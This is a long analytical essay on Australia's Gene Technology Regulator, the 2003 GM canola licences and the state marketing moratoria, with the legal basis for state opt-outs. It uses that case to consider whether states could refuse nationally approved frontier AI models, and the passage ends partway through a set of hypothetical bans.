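# State opt-outs under a national technology regulator: GM crop bans and what they suggest for AI safety law

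## GM crops, federations and the question for AI

In 2003 Australia's Gene Technology Regulator approved two kinds of genetically modified (GM) canola for commercial growing anywhere in the country. The Regulator is an independent office holder who licenses work with GM organisms under a federal law, the Gene Technology Act 2000. Most canola-growing states still banned the crop for at least five years. Their official reason was that they feared losing overseas customers who did not want GM grain, and they left the question of safety to the Regulator. A ban on growing a nationally approved GM crop to protect markets is called a marketing moratorium.

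Bayer CropScience received the first licence on 25 July 2003. *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan DIR 021/2002* (2003), from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR), concluded that Bayer's seven GM lines were as safe for people and the environment as ordinary canola, so the licence carried only minimal conditions. Monsanto received a licence for its Roundup Ready canola on 19 December. Sue Meek, then the Regulator, announced that approval in OGTR's *Joint Regulatory Decision on Monsanto GM Canola* (2003) and noted that industry and the state governments were still discussing marketability and trade, which she treated as separate from health and the environment.

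The states began to act before the federal regulator made her decision. In early March, the premier of New South Wales campaigned for election on a ban of at least three years on commercial GM food crops, and gave the approaching federal decision as a major reason, according to Young (2003) in *States, Feds divided on GM crops*. Western Australia's cabinet was already preparing legislation. By the day Bayer received its licence, every state except Queensland had announced a moratorium, according to Burton (2003) in *AUSTRALIA*, a news agency report from Canberra. Queensland's climate did not suit Bayer's canola anyway. Bayer undertook to work with state governments on a "staged and orderly" introduction, according to OGTR's *Decision on Issuing a Licence for Application DIR 021/2002* (2003).

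Farmers planted the first commercial GM canola in 2008. Most of the bans have since ended, but Tasmania, the Australian Capital Territory and Kangaroo Island in South Australia still forbid GM canola. OGTR's *Snapshot of Genetically Modified (GM) Canola in Australia* (2025) puts the GM share of the country's canola at about 46 per cent in 2024.

### Why farmers wanted GM canola and exporters feared it

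Canola is a type of oilseed rape. Processors crush its seed for cooking oil and margarine and sell the remaining meal as animal feed. A GM crop is one whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another organism, which crossbreeding could not do.

Both crops approved in 2003 were modified mainly to survive a weedkiller. Glyphosate, the herbicide that Monsanto sells as Roundup, kills plants by disabling an enzyme they need to live. OGTR's *DIR 020/2002* describes two genes added to Monsanto's canola. One makes a version of the enzyme that still works when glyphosate is present, and the other makes a protein that breaks the herbicide down. A farmer can then spray a whole field after the crop has come up, killing the weeds but not the canola. Bayer's canola, InVigor, tolerates a different herbicide, glufosinate. It also carries genes that help breeders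 produce hybrid seed. One parent line cannot make pollen, the other restores fertility in the offspring, and the hybrid grows more vigorously than either parent.

Australian growers already had herbicide-tolerant canola before GM varieties arrived. They had been sowing non-GM canola that tolerated triazine herbicides since 1993, and by 2010 it made up an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the crop, according to *The Agronomic Environmental, Economic and Co-existence Impacts of GM Canola*, a study by the Birchip Cropping Group (BCG), a farmers' research organisation. But this canola yielded less, contained less oil and relied on herbicides that linger in the soil and can reach groundwater. BCG surveyed growers in New South Wales and Victoria by telephone over the first three GM seasons, from 2008 to 2010. Those who had switched to GM canola reported better control of weeds, particularly ryegrass,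 which had become resistant to other sprays. They also paid more for weed control, largely because Monsanto charged a fee for the technology, and grain buyers offered them $10 to $15 a tonne less than for non-GM seed.

Exporters had different worries, which were more about wheat and barley than canola. *Market Access Issues for GM Products* (Foster, Berry and Hogan 2003), a study by the federal government's agricultural economics agency, valued Australia's canola at about $561 million a year and its wheat at about $4.5 billion. The same trucks, silos and ships handle both. If a few GM canola seeds turned up in a cargo of wheat or barley, a strict buyer might reject the whole cargo. Saudi Arabia, which took 29 per cent of Australia's feed barley exports, had indicated that it might stop buying if Australia grew any GM grain. According to Burton, a manager at the Australian Wheat Board, the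 main wheat exporter, told a South Australian inquiry that buyers of more than half its exports by volume wanted GM-free certification.

Whether a country can sell both GM and non-GM grain depends largely on how much accidental mixing its buyers will tolerate. Segregation means keeping the two apart from seed to sale so that each can be marketed as what it is. Foster and colleagues reasoned that buffer strips between fields and ordinary care in the silos would be enough to meet a tolerance of 5 per cent, but that a country growing both would find segregation very difficult, and perhaps impossible, if the tolerance were zero. A representative of the bulk grain handlers told the same inquiry that none of their systems could guarantee zero mixing.

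Canada was the obvious test case, and both sides could cite it. It adopted GM canola in the mid-1990s. The European Union did not admit the crop, and Canadian canola sales to Europe fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1994–95, their best year, to about a thousand tonnes four years later. Yet Canada's total canola exports reached a record in 2000–01, because Japan, China and Mexico bought more than enough to make up the difference. Foster and colleagues also found that Canada and the United States kept selling wheat to the buyers that worried Australian exporters, and that non-GM canola sold in bulk earned no clear price premium. Non-GM canola shipped in containers, mostly to Japan, did earn a small premium of US$5 to $10 a tonne.

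On this evidence, the fear of losing the wheat and barley trade looks exaggerated. It was harder to dismiss in 2003 than it is now, because Australia was then the main exporter of non-GM canola and nobody could introduce GM crops as an experiment and then undo it. The market for non-GM canola was also real, and more than twenty years later Wells (2025), in *Australia ships 155,289t July canola as China hopes build*, still expected Europe to remain Australia's major market for non-GM seed.

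### Two governments over the same field

A federation divides power between a national government and state or provincial governments, usually through a constitution. Each level has some subjects of its own and shares others. In Australia, the federal Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act, the states and territories passed matching laws, and all the governments signed an agreement to run the system together. The resulting National Gene Technology Scheme makes every government in the country responsible for gene technology.

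The scheme made one national assessor responsible for safety and deliberately excluded economics from its assessments. OGTR explained in 2003 that people consulted on the Act had asked for a system that looked only at health and the environment, because they feared that arguments about costs and export markets would compromise the science. The Regulator therefore drew no conclusion about how GM canola would affect farm incomes or trade, which left the states to judge those effects.

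The line between safety and market concerns is not always clear, because both can arise from the same fact. Pollen from GM canola will fertilise some ordinary plants nearby. The OGTR rated this as highly likely close to the crop but judged the risk negligible, since the resulting plants would have no advantage unless sprayed with glufosinate, and farmers could remove them by the usual means. The premier of New South Wales cited the same cross-pollination as the reason for a pause. The two governments agreed on the biology but were asking different questions about it, since an organic grower or a barley exporter may still lose a sale over a harmless stray gene.

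People who doubted the safety finding could also support a ban justified on trade grounds. A Greenpeace campaigner whom Burton interviewed objected that the Regulator had approved the crop without peer-reviewed studies of its effects on health and the environment. Both that objection and the Wheat Board's were reasons to support a moratorium, and we can't tell from the moratorium itself which of them persuaded a given legislator.

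A few terms recur in disputes of this kind:

- An opt-out is a power that the higher level of government grants to a lower one, to refuse within its own territory what the higher level has approved. Tasmania relies on one to keep GM canola off its farms until 2029.
- A subnational veto is any state, provincial or local rule that blocks a nationally permitted technology, whether or not national law grants the power. A town council that banned a licensed crop on its own initiative would be attempting one, even if no statute gave councils a role.
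- Preemption is the displacement of state or local law by national law, through an express clause or because a court infers it. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US Congress declined to enact in July 2025, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, would have been an example.
- A national floor lets states demand more than the national rule, and a national ceiling forbids it. If national law required a five-metre gap between GM and ordinary canola, a state could insist on fifty metres under a floor but not under a ceiling.
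- Regulatory fragmentation means differing rules across jurisdictions for the same product, with the costs and the opportunities to learn that follow. In 2005 a farmer could lawfully sow GM canola in Queensland but not across the border in New South Wales.

In these terms the Australian states had an opt-out, but a narrow one, confined to trade and marketing.

### If a state refuses an approved AI model

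AI law has a similar problem. If a national body examines a frontier model and judges it safe enough to release, may a state still refuse it? Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them or by the size of their developer.

If a state may opt out, much depends on the permitted grounds. A state might distrust the national tests and want to run its own. Or it might accept them but object to protect local jobs, or because it does not want the model in its schools and courts. The Australian scheme would allow only something like the second kind of objection, and the pollen example suggests that a state could easily present the first kind as the second.

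State opt-outs may also affect how the national assessor makes decisions. An assessor who knows that states can refuse for economic reasons may find it easier to leave economics out of the assessment. But if states keep overriding its approvals, the assessor could lose public authority or start adjusting its decisions to avoid further refusals. Both effects are plausible in advance, which is a reason to look at a country that has had this arrangement for two decades. In the United States, the relation between federal and state authority over AI is unsettled, and the binding rules come from the states and sectoral regulators.

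Several writers have compared genetic engineering with AI. The essay *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "a precautionary tale for AI governance", opens by describing a promising, feared and much-hyped technology that could be either one. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption as analogues for AI. Vermeer considered none of the four perfect, but thought the governance of genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. The study's main themes are shared norms, the difference between controlling physical and non-physical things, and partnerships between government and industry, rather than the division of power within a federation.

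The closest comparison comes from Australia. Powles and Yusoff (2024), in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, urged the government to model AI regulation on the Gene Technology Regulator, which they praised for its single mission, expert committees and public consultation. Haris Yusoff developed the case at length in a law review article, *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), arguing that Australia was about to copy the wrong law. In Yusoff's view, the European Union's AI Act pursues both safety and the growth of the AI industry, and it lets companies decide their own systems' risk categories. The Gene Technology Act's only object is protection. It prohibits all work with GM organisms until the scheme permits it, applies from the research stage and puts an independent expert in charge of assessing the risks. Yusoff wants Australian AI law, above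 all for AI in health care, to borrow these features.

The 2024 piece had maintained that regulation of this kind "saves" innovation, but Yusoff concedes in the article that the protective approach would probably curb both innovation and uptake of AI. Scale is another difficulty. The gene technology scheme had assessed 944 applications in its two main licensing streams since 2001, while Australia alone has around 650 AI companies, and Australians also use products from foreign firms. Yusoff proposes working sector by sector and placing internal safety bodies in institutions such as hospitals, as the gene technology scheme already does in laboratories.

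Yusoff's article does not mention the state crop bans. Yusoff lists the state acts that mirror the federal one but omits those that stopped federally approved crops from being planted. Yusoff writes that the agreement between the governments "facilitates a consistent national scheme", sets up a regular meeting of ministers and requires a review at least every five years, but does not mention a state's power to refuse a crop. The title of one source describes the states as "taking divergent positions", but Yusoff cites it on other points, such as the separation of political concerns from scientific expertise.

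This is a large gap in an argument about what to borrow from Australia. Yusoff admires the Regulator for excluding economic benefit from its assessments and keeping politics at a distance. But in Australia, state governments took up the economic and political objections to GM canola and acted on them. A country that copied only the national regulator would need another way to deal with such objections.

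Yusoff comes closest to the subject in discussing a 2019 dispute over new gene-editing techniques, some of which the government proposed to exempt from regulation. The Greens, a minor party in the federal Parliament, objected that organic farmers would struggle to guarantee GMO-free produce and that Australia's "clean" reputation would suffer. Parliament at first let the change stand, but on Yusoff's account the government repealed the item a year later, after public protest. Yusoff presents the episode as a success for community input. The Greens' objection was also about marketing, much like those the states had raised in 2003, but this time it was directed at the national rules.

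## How Australia's regulator assesses a GM crop

Monsanto applied for its canola licence in June 2002 and Bayer followed in July. Both had already grown their crops in Australian field trials, but nobody could sow the seed commercially until the Regulator had assessed it. The law requiring this assessment was a year old and had replaced a voluntary system in which the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee oversaw trials.

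The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Gene Technology Act 2000* (2000), in its official text as of 2016, makes "dealing with" a GM organism an offence unless the dealing falls into one of five authorised streams. Dealing covers experimenting with, making, breeding, growing, importing, transporting and disposing of the organism, and possessing or supplying it for any of those purposes. The regulations exempt some dealings and list others as notifiable low risk dealings, which people may carry out without a licence if they follow set rules. The GMO Register lists dealings open to anyone, subject to any conditions in the entry. A minister can authorise dealings temporarily in an emergency, a stream that did not exist in 2003. All other dealings need a licence from the Regulator.

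Someone who knowingly works outside these streams faces up to two years in prison or a fine of 500 penalty units (federal law sets the dollar value of a unit). The maximum rises to five years or 2,000 units if the offence causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage to people or the environment. The higher maximum applies only if the prosecution proves that the offender intended the damage or was reckless about it.

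A GM canola crop grows in the open, so it needs a licence for a "dealing involving intentional release" (DIR). Each canola application has this abbreviation in its number.

### From filing to a draft plan

An applicant must describe the parent plant, the GM version, what people will do with the GM plant, how it interacts with its surroundings, the risks and how to manage them. The applicant's Institutional Biosafety Committee, which organisations set up under the Regulator's guidelines, adds supporting information. The Regulator's staff check that the file is complete. In 2003 the Regulator then had 170 working days (about eight months) to decide, excluding time spent waiting for the applicant.

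Bayer's application for its GM canola took a year, partly because the Regulator had to wait for missing documents. The application mentioned an industry protocol for keeping GM and non-GM canola apart, and Bayer's own crop management plan, but included neither. The Regulator "stopped the clock" until the documents arrived in late December 2002, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2003) for the crop.

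Every release licence is based on a risk assessment and a risk management plan. The assessment lists the ways the organism might do harm and rates each on a six-step scale from negligible to very high, by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The plan sets out what conditions, if any, would keep those risks acceptable. The Act and its regulations require the Regulator to consider what the plant was like before modification, what the new genes do, whether the plant or its genes could spread and persist, whether the plant could poison or crowd out other species, and how large the release would be.

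The Regulator draws on the applicant's data, results from earlier trials, foreign regulators' findings and scientific literature. The Bayer assessment cites unpublished reports from AgrEvo, a predecessor of Bayer's crop business, on seed composition and on the allergy potential of one of the introduced proteins. This lends some support to Greenpeace's complaint about the lack of peer-reviewed studies, although the assessment also cites many journal articles, particularly on pollen and crossbreeding. The Regulator accepted some details of Bayer's gene constructs as commercially confidential, so only the expert groups she consulted, and not the public, could see them.

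### Who advises and who decides

Before drafting the plan, the Regulator must seek advice from the states and territories, the Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee, certain federal agencies, the environment minister and relevant local councils. She must consult them again on the draft, and the public then has at least 30 days to comment, or at least 50 if she thinks the release may pose a significant risk. The Act now lets the Regulator skip the first round for small experimental releases.

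State governments take part in the safety assessment by advising the Regulator on health and the environment. The Regulator must consider their advice but does not have to follow it.

The technical committee provides scientific advice. Ministers must consult a second committee, the Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee, before they issue a policy principle, a type of rule that binds the Regulator. The Regulator does not have to consult this second committee on an application.

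Those ministers come from the federal, state and territory governments. According to the National Gene Technology Scheme, their joint meeting issues policy principles, guidelines and codes of practice, approves new regulations, and approves the appointment and dismissal of the Regulator. Under the Act, nobody may direct the Regulator to grant or refuse a particular application, or tell her what conditions to attach. She must "have regard to" the ministers' guidelines on risk, and must refuse a licence that would be inconsistent with one of their policy principles. So politicians can influence licensing through general rules and their choice of Regulator, but they have no vote on a given crop. This separation seems to protect individual decisions well, but it is weaker over a longer period because the same ministers can rewrite the rules.

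Bayer's draft plan drew 256 written submissions from the public, 531 campaign letters and emails, and five petitions with 471 signatures. Officials sorted the concerns into eleven types. Six were within the scope of the Act, including health, pollen flow and Bayer's suitability as a licence holder. Two, on herbicides and food, were the responsibility of other agencies. The remaining three, including economic and market effects, were outside the assessment. The assessment also could not take account of letters that opposed GM crops without raising a risk to health or the environment.

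In response to the submissions, officials revised the document to explain weediness at greater length, added recent research on crossing with weeds, and reconsidered how likely the new genes were to establish themselves in wild relatives. The changes they listed included no new licence conditions. Public comment on the Monsanto application closed on 28 November 2003, and the Regulator issued the licence three weeks later, which left little time for a late submission to alter her conclusion.

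### The risks of two herbicide-tolerant canolas

Bayer sought approval for seven lines, each descended from a single insertion of new genes. It planned to sell only hybrids of two of them and included the other five to match its approvals overseas. Four of those five carried an antibiotic-resistance gene, which breeders use to identify successfully modified plants.

The Regulator rated the risk of poisoning or allergy as negligible. People eat only canola's oil, which contains no protein or DNA, so they would have little contact with the new proteins. Those proteins come from common bacteria, break down quickly in digestion and caused no harm in toxicity tests at high doses. Feeding studies in animals found no ill effects. The GM canola had the same levels of natural toxicants as ordinary varieties.

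The risk of weeds required more argument. Canola drops seed at harvest, and the plants that come up the next season, called volunteers, are a nuisance to the following crop. Tolerance to a herbicide helps a volunteer only if somebody sprays that herbicide. Glufosinate had no other registered use in broad-acre farming, so Bayer's glufosinate-tolerant volunteers would seldom benefit. Glyphosate-tolerant volunteers would benefit more often, because Australians used glyphosate widely on farms and roadsides. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan* (2003) for Roundup Ready canola still rated the added risk of weediness as negligible, since other herbicides and mechanical methods would kill the plants. But the Regulator accepted that glyphosate-tolerant volunteers could appear on land where nobody had sown the crop, and that the farmer would then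 have to control them another way. She treated this as a matter of farm practice and cost, with no environmental harm that required a licence condition.

New genes could also reach wild relatives. The assessors distinguished hybridisation, a single cross that produces mixed offspring, from introgression, in which the gene becomes established over later generations. Hybrids with *Brassica rapa*, a close relative that grows as a weed, were likely near a canola field, but they would be less fit than their parents, and the Regulator rated the risk as very low. She gave the same rating to crosses with wild radish, which would be much rarer.

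Heavy use of one herbicide can also produce resistant weeds without gene transfer. The Regulator discussed this in both assessments but left the remedy to the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority, which registers farm chemicals. That agency attached resistance-management conditions to the two herbicides. Food Standards Australia New Zealand, the food safety agency, had separately approved the oil. So a GM food crop needed clearance from three national regulators, none of which was responsible for deciding whether growing it would be profitable.

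### The decision, the licence and its enforcement

The Regulator may issue a licence only if she is satisfied that any risks can be managed to protect people and the environment. She must also find the applicant suitable, after considering its relevant convictions, cancelled licences and capacity to comply. The Regulator found Bayer suitable based on its compliance record and the management of its Australian business.

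Under the safety test, a risky crop can win approval for a small trial if the conditions are strict enough. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator had licensed Bayer in July 2002 to grow the same canola at 30 sites, covering 106 hectares, with containment measures. For a commercial release, the Regulator considered whether conditions would work and whether she could enforce them across so many farms, with a crop whose pollen travels. She concluded that she should approve a release on this scale only if the risks were low enough to need no special controls. She therefore assessed both canolas as if nobody would keep them apart from other crops, and found them no riskier than ordinary canola.

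The resulting licence allowed "all persons in Australia" to carry out all dealings with Bayer's seven lines, and it had no expiry date. Most of the duties fell on Bayer rather than on growers. Within 30 days, the company had to supply a reliable method of detecting its GM canola, so that the Regulator could tell whether a given plant came under the licence. Each year it had to report the amount of each line grown in each state and territory, along with any harm or unintended effect. It also had to pass on new information about risks immediately, admit inspectors and remain an accredited organisation. Monsanto's licence carried similar oversight conditions.

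If new evidence appears, the Regulator can add conditions, order the company to take protective steps, or suspend or cancel the licence. Breaching a condition is an offence, and a licence holder who does so knowingly commits a separate offence each day the breach continues. These powers are strong, but the Regulator can use them only if someone notices a problem, and much of the routine information comes from the company. The Regulator also promised a public report on Bayer's canola after three years of commercial planting. Bayer had intended to supply seed from 2004, but the state bans delayed commercial planting.

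The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) still listed Monsanto's licence as current in May 2026. OGTR's *Register-003* (2024), prepared in August 2024, is a new assessment for placing Roundup Ready canola on the GMO Register. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) would change the procedure by introducing new risk tiers and adding a permit as a further form of authorisation, but officials were still drafting the changes in June 2026.

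### Why market access fell outside the assessment

The Act's object is to protect health, safety and the environment. The matters the Regulator must consider follow from that object, and none of them concerns prices, farm incomes or trade.

The Regulator cannot consider economic effects, so she cannot refuse a harmless crop because farmers would lose customers or license a dangerous one because they would profit. A licence is therefore not an endorsement of the crop's value, and a variety that nobody wants to buy could still receive one. In the Monsanto assessment, officials did remark that glyphosate might benefit the environment by replacing more toxic or persistent herbicides, but they did not use that benefit to offset a risk.

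The Act's approach to uncertainty does not help an anxious exporter either. Yusoff writes that the Act does not refer explicitly to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should take care before the science is settled. It does contain a familiar version of that principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Because this version concerns damage to the environment, a barley grower unsure how Saudi buyers would react could not invoke it.

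The Belgian government had more discretion than Australia's Regulator. In 2002 it refused Bayer permission to field-test herbicide-tolerant GM canola, and later official advice indicated that this was partly because GM traces might reach nearby farms and honey. In Australia, such traces mattered to the Regulator only if they were harmful.

The licence did not require the segregation plans because of the same limit. Some people who made submissions asked why it wouldn't. The Regulator had held up the application to get the plans, but she was checking for risks to health and the environment, and she found that the plans were meant to keep GM and non-GM canola as separate as buyers required. Since mixing the two would harm nobody, she had no safety reason to make separation compulsory. A council of federal and state agriculture ministers had already considered the introduction of GM crops a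 matter for industry self-regulation with government oversight.

This meant that the national licence gave no binding protection to growers who feared losing a market. It also made it easier for a state to protect them, because a ban on marketing grounds would not contradict the Regulator. The Act allowed for the possibility that states might reserve areas for GM or non-GM crops for marketing purposes, and ministers were preparing a policy principle to recognise such areas.

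The two assessments describe the effect of state action differently. In July 2003, officials wrote that the states' measures did not prevent approval of Bayer's canola but "may influence the rate of take-up". In December, they stated more bluntly that even with its licence, Monsanto would need approval from the states with restrictions before anyone could grow Roundup Ready canola there.

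## The clause that lets states refuse an approved crop

A state parliament can make laws about farming, so it does not need federal permission to ban a crop. It does need some assurance that a federal licence won't override the ban, and section 21 of the Gene Technology Act partly provides that assurance. The section lets the federal, state and territory ministers issue policy principles on a short list of subjects, including the recognition of areas that a state has set aside by law so that growers can sell GM crops, non-GM crops or both as such.

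A state first designates an area under its own law. The ministers then recognise such areas in a policy principle, after consulting the Regulator, her advisory committees and any industry, environmental and consumer groups they consider appropriate. Section 57 then forbids the Regulator from issuing a licence inconsistent with the principle.

*Genetic Modification-Free Zones* (2002), a consultation paper by the Government of Western Australia, explained the limits of the clause. Ministers can recognise only areas that a state sets aside for marketing reasons, because the Regulator already deals with health and the environment. The areas must concern crops, not GM animals or microbes, and must be created under state or territory law, so a town council cannot create one. The Act sets no maximum size. The paper suggested a council district or a port's catchment as possible boundaries, but a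 state could also use its own border.

On 24 May 2002, ministers agreed to start work on a principle, according to the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Policy principles* (2003). Officials published a draft a year later, and on 31 July 2003 ministers approved the Gene Technology (Recognition of Designated Areas) Principle 2003. Bayer had received its canola licence six days earlier. The Principle appeared in the government gazette on 5 September, more than three months before Monsanto received its licence.

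### Why the federal government needed the states

The Australian Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may legislate, and the list includes trade only with other countries and between states. The Gene Technology Act therefore relies on several powers. Section 13 applies the Act to companies, to interstate and overseas trade, and to anything a person does that may spread diseases or pests, among other things. A farmer who has no company and sells canola to a mill in the same state would come under the Act only if growing the crop might spread a disease or pest.

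EDO's *The new law governing genetically modified organisms*, a note by an environmental law centre, listed others that federal law might not cover, including some individuals, state departments and universities that neither worked with companies nor traded across state borders. The matching state and territory laws, which the federal Regulator administers, were meant to close these gaps.

This arrangement gave each state some bargaining power. *Other issues*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's 2000 report on the bill, warned that the federal government could not make the states amend their laws in step, and that the scheme could quickly stop being national if a few refused. Tasmania had already announced that it would not sign the agreement between the governments unless the law let states opt out.

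### The opt-out that Tasmania wanted

The original plan contained a much broader opt-out than the Act does. In 1997 a group of federal and state officials agreed that any government could refuse a GM organism, or add its own conditions, if it considered the risk to health, the environment or trade within its territory unacceptable.

By August 1999 the officials had changed their minds and wanted the Regulator to have the final word on health and the environment. They reasoned that if the Regulator made a flawed decision, the governments should review the national system together and not set up state systems beside it. In their discussion paper that October, they still allowed a state to refuse a crop for reasons such as local trade, but warned of constitutional and trade problems.

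Public consultation in late 1999 produced demands that were hard to reconcile. People wanted one national system without differing local decisions, but they also wanted states to be able to opt out and the Regulator to leave trade out of its decisions. Every government except Tasmania's then accepted legal advice as a reason to omit an explicit opt-out from the federal bill.

Tasmania told the Senate committee that its farmers could not compete on volume and depended on premium markets, where the island's "clean, green" image helped them. It wanted to decide crop by crop and district by district, with the option of refusing completely. The campaign group GE-Free Tasmania told the committee that one company, Lactos, expected to lose $12 million a year without its GM-free status.

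Other businesses in the state disagreed. Serve-Ag, an agricultural company, doubted that Tasmania had to be completely GM-free to keep its image. Tasmanian Alkaloids, which processed poppies for medicines, wanted an exception for small trials of GM poppies. Aventis, which was testing GM canola, objected to a temporary ban that Tasmania had imposed in July 2000 by declaring GM plants to be pests. The company had approval for 13 trials that spring, and its lawyers thought it had a high chance of overturning the declaration.

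Victoria's premier, Steve Bracks, preferred GM-free zones to a formal opt-out because they would leave the national scheme intact. The federal government suggested that ministers protect such zones through a policy principle. Tasmania replied that the other ministers might never issue the principle, or might change it later. The Organic Federation of Australia also disliked having to win over a majority of ministers. Both objections were reasonable, since section 21 says only that ministers "may" issue a principle, and the law lets them amend or revoke it.

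The committee rejected any right to withdraw from the national system but sympathised with Tasmania. It said that some provisions already required the Regulator to accept a state's wish to prevent a release, and recommended strengthening them. Under the Act, however, the Regulator can reject a state's advice. In November 2000 federal and state officials agreed instead that a state could refuse a crop on marketing grounds, according to Echo Education's *Genetically modified food*, a guide for schools. Critics complained that this gave states no power to act on environmental grounds. The marketing provision is paragraph (aa), between (a) and (b), which suggests that the drafters added it late.

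### The legal advice against a broad opt-out

The main constitutional worry was section 99, which forbids the federal government to prefer one state over another in any law of trade, commerce or revenue. The Australian Government Solicitor, the federal government's own legal office, advised that the High Court had begun to read the Constitution less formally, and so might treat the gene technology law as a trade law and strike down the opt-out. Tasmania's lawyers answered that the bill regulated safety, and that the opt-out did not prefer any state because every state could use it.

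The final wording avoids much of this problem because the federal Act applies the same rule everywhere. Any difference between Tasmania and Queensland comes from their own parliaments, which section 99 does not restrain. Tasmania's argument about equal treatment may have been right, but the other governments did not want the scheme to depend on it.

Section 92, which guarantees free trade among the states, was less of a problem. Lawyers on both sides thought a ban would probably survive if it applied equally to local and interstate trade, because it would not protect local sellers from interstate competitors. A ban on GM seed from other states would be much harder to defend if the state let its own farmers grow GM crops.

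Advice on World Trade Organization (WTO) rules was more divided. Federal lawyers warned that a measure responding only to consumers' concerns, without a scientific basis, would breach Australia's obligations. Tasmania's advisers thought that a GM-free zone could lawfully protect a product's purity or marketing image. Separate federal advice found that WTO rules allowed such zones in principle but restricted how a government could create them.

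In Australia, marketing became the accepted reason for a state to refuse a crop, even though federal trade lawyers had thought a purely commercial reason would be the hardest to defend abroad. A WTO dispute could expose Australia to trade sanctions, but it would not by itself invalidate the state's law.

### Why a federal licence does not defeat the ban

Under section 109 of the Constitution, a state law that is inconsistent with a valid federal law is invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. The two laws can be inconsistent because nobody could obey both, because the state law takes away a right the federal law grants, or because the federal Parliament meant its law to cover the whole subject.

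A farmer can obey both a GM canola licence and a state ban by sowing something else, because the licence permits growing the crop but doesn't require it.

It is harder to say whether the licence grants a right, because Bayer's covered "all persons in Australia", which could sound like a right to grow its canola anywhere in the country. But the Act makes unlicensed dealings an offence, and a licence lifts that prohibition. It need not remove other legal obstacles, just as a driving licence does not entitle anyone to use a closed road. Section 21 supports this interpretation because it shows that Parliament expected states to set aside areas for non-GM crops, so it can hardly have meant every licence to override those decisions.

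Section 16 addresses the possibility that the federal Act covers the whole subject by declaring that the Act is not intended to exclude any state law "capable of operating concurrently" with it. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave general environmental, fisheries and land management laws as examples. Section 16 also protects laws aimed specifically at GM organisms, with one important exception.

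The federal government can remove a state law from the protection of section 16 by listing it in regulations. It may do this only if the law singles out GM organisms and the state has no matching gene technology law in force. A crop ban singles out GM organisms, so a state can protect its ban from being listed only by joining the national scheme with a matching law. Tasmania told the Senate committee in 2000 that it would be "of grave concern" if the federal government used these provisions against its measures to protect farming.

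The federal minister also cannot easily get around this by withdrawing recognition from the state's matching law. The minister may do so only if the state requests it, if the state amended the law without the agreement of a majority of ministers that included the federal one, or if the state failed to make amendments that such a majority had agreed. Parliament thus gave states a practical reason to join the scheme, even if they disliked GM crops.

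### Does a designated area shrink the licence?

People at the time disagreed about what designation would do to the national licence. The Government of Western Australia expected it to "restrict licensing" to places outside a GM-free zone. *States flex their muscles over GM-free zones* (Young, 2002) reported that Bob Phelps, the director of a lobby group critical of GM crops, also thought designation would effectively stop the Regulator from licensing crops for such zones. On this view, the licence would not cover GM-free zones, so a farmer who planted the crop in one would break federal law as well as state law.

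Alternatively, the licence covers the whole country and only state law forbids planting. The New South Wales Government drafted its moratorium this way. The Act's object is to regulate, for marketing purposes, the growing of "licensed GM food plants", so it covers plants that already have a federal licence.

The wording of the federal Act leaves some room for the first view. Section 57 restricts the licences that the Regulator may issue, so ministers could in theory write a principle that forces her to exclude designated areas. But a designation has no such effect on its own, because the Regulator must follow the ministers' principle, not the state's decision. Nor does section 57 cancel a licence already granted. Lawson, in *Information Asymmetry, GMOs and Strict Liability Under the Gene Technology Act 2000*, described the 2003 Principle as requiring the Regulator to recognise the states'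 right to designate areas. She could recognise that right and still issue a national licence.

For canola, the evidence favours the second view. Bayer's nationwide licence predated the Principle. Monsanto's came afterwards, but officials still treated state approval as the only obstacle to planting in the states with restrictions. If the licence had excluded those states, their approval alone would not have been enough. Farmers in New South Wales and Victoria who began growing GM canola in 2008 relied on licences issued in 2003. The bans made planting unlawful under state law but left the national licence intact.

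Because the federal licence stays national, a state has to police its own ban, and farmers can plant when the ban ends without waiting for another federal assessment. Keeping the licence national also has a constitutional advantage, because a federal licence that allowed planting in Queensland but not Tasmania might revive the argument about preference under section 99.

### Ludlow's three sets of rules

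In *Gene Technology Regulation and the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999* (2004), the legal scholar Karinne Ludlow examined how the state bans fitted with two federal laws. She wrote that the Gene Technology Act does not address every risk of releasing a GM organism. The state moratoria deal with social and economic effects. The general federal environment law of 1999 covers some environmental concerns, but only if a release triggers that law.

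Seen this way, the bans fill a gap rather than repeat the Regulator's work. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions around the world* describes a similar division, in which states accept the Regulator's findings on health and the environment but have reserved the power to make laws about markets. Ludlow's account also points to a weakness. If an environmental concern falls outside the Gene Technology Act and does not trigger the 1999 law, no federal body may assess it. A state cannot use the marketing provision to do so and would have to rely on its ordinary environmental laws.

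In *Seeds, Weeds and Greed* (2002), Rogers considered whether the federal Act might be invalid because licensing GM crops took property from neighbouring farmers by permitting contamination of their land. The Constitution requires the federal government to pay fair compensation when it acquires property, and the Act provided none. A successful challenge on this ground would have threatened the licences but not the state bans.

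Those neighbours had few other options at the federal level. EDO pointed out that a company could appeal on the merits if the Regulator refused it a licence, but a neighbouring farmer could not appeal if the Regulator granted one. That gave farmers worried about losing a GM-free market more reason to lobby the state government.

### Three imaginary bans

Suppose a state bans GM canola statewide for ten years to protect sales to overseas buyers who want non-GM grain. This law fits section 21 well because it concerns a crop, comes from a state parliament and aims to keep non-GM canola separate for marketing. If the state also has a matching gene technology law, the federal government cannot list the ban under section 16.

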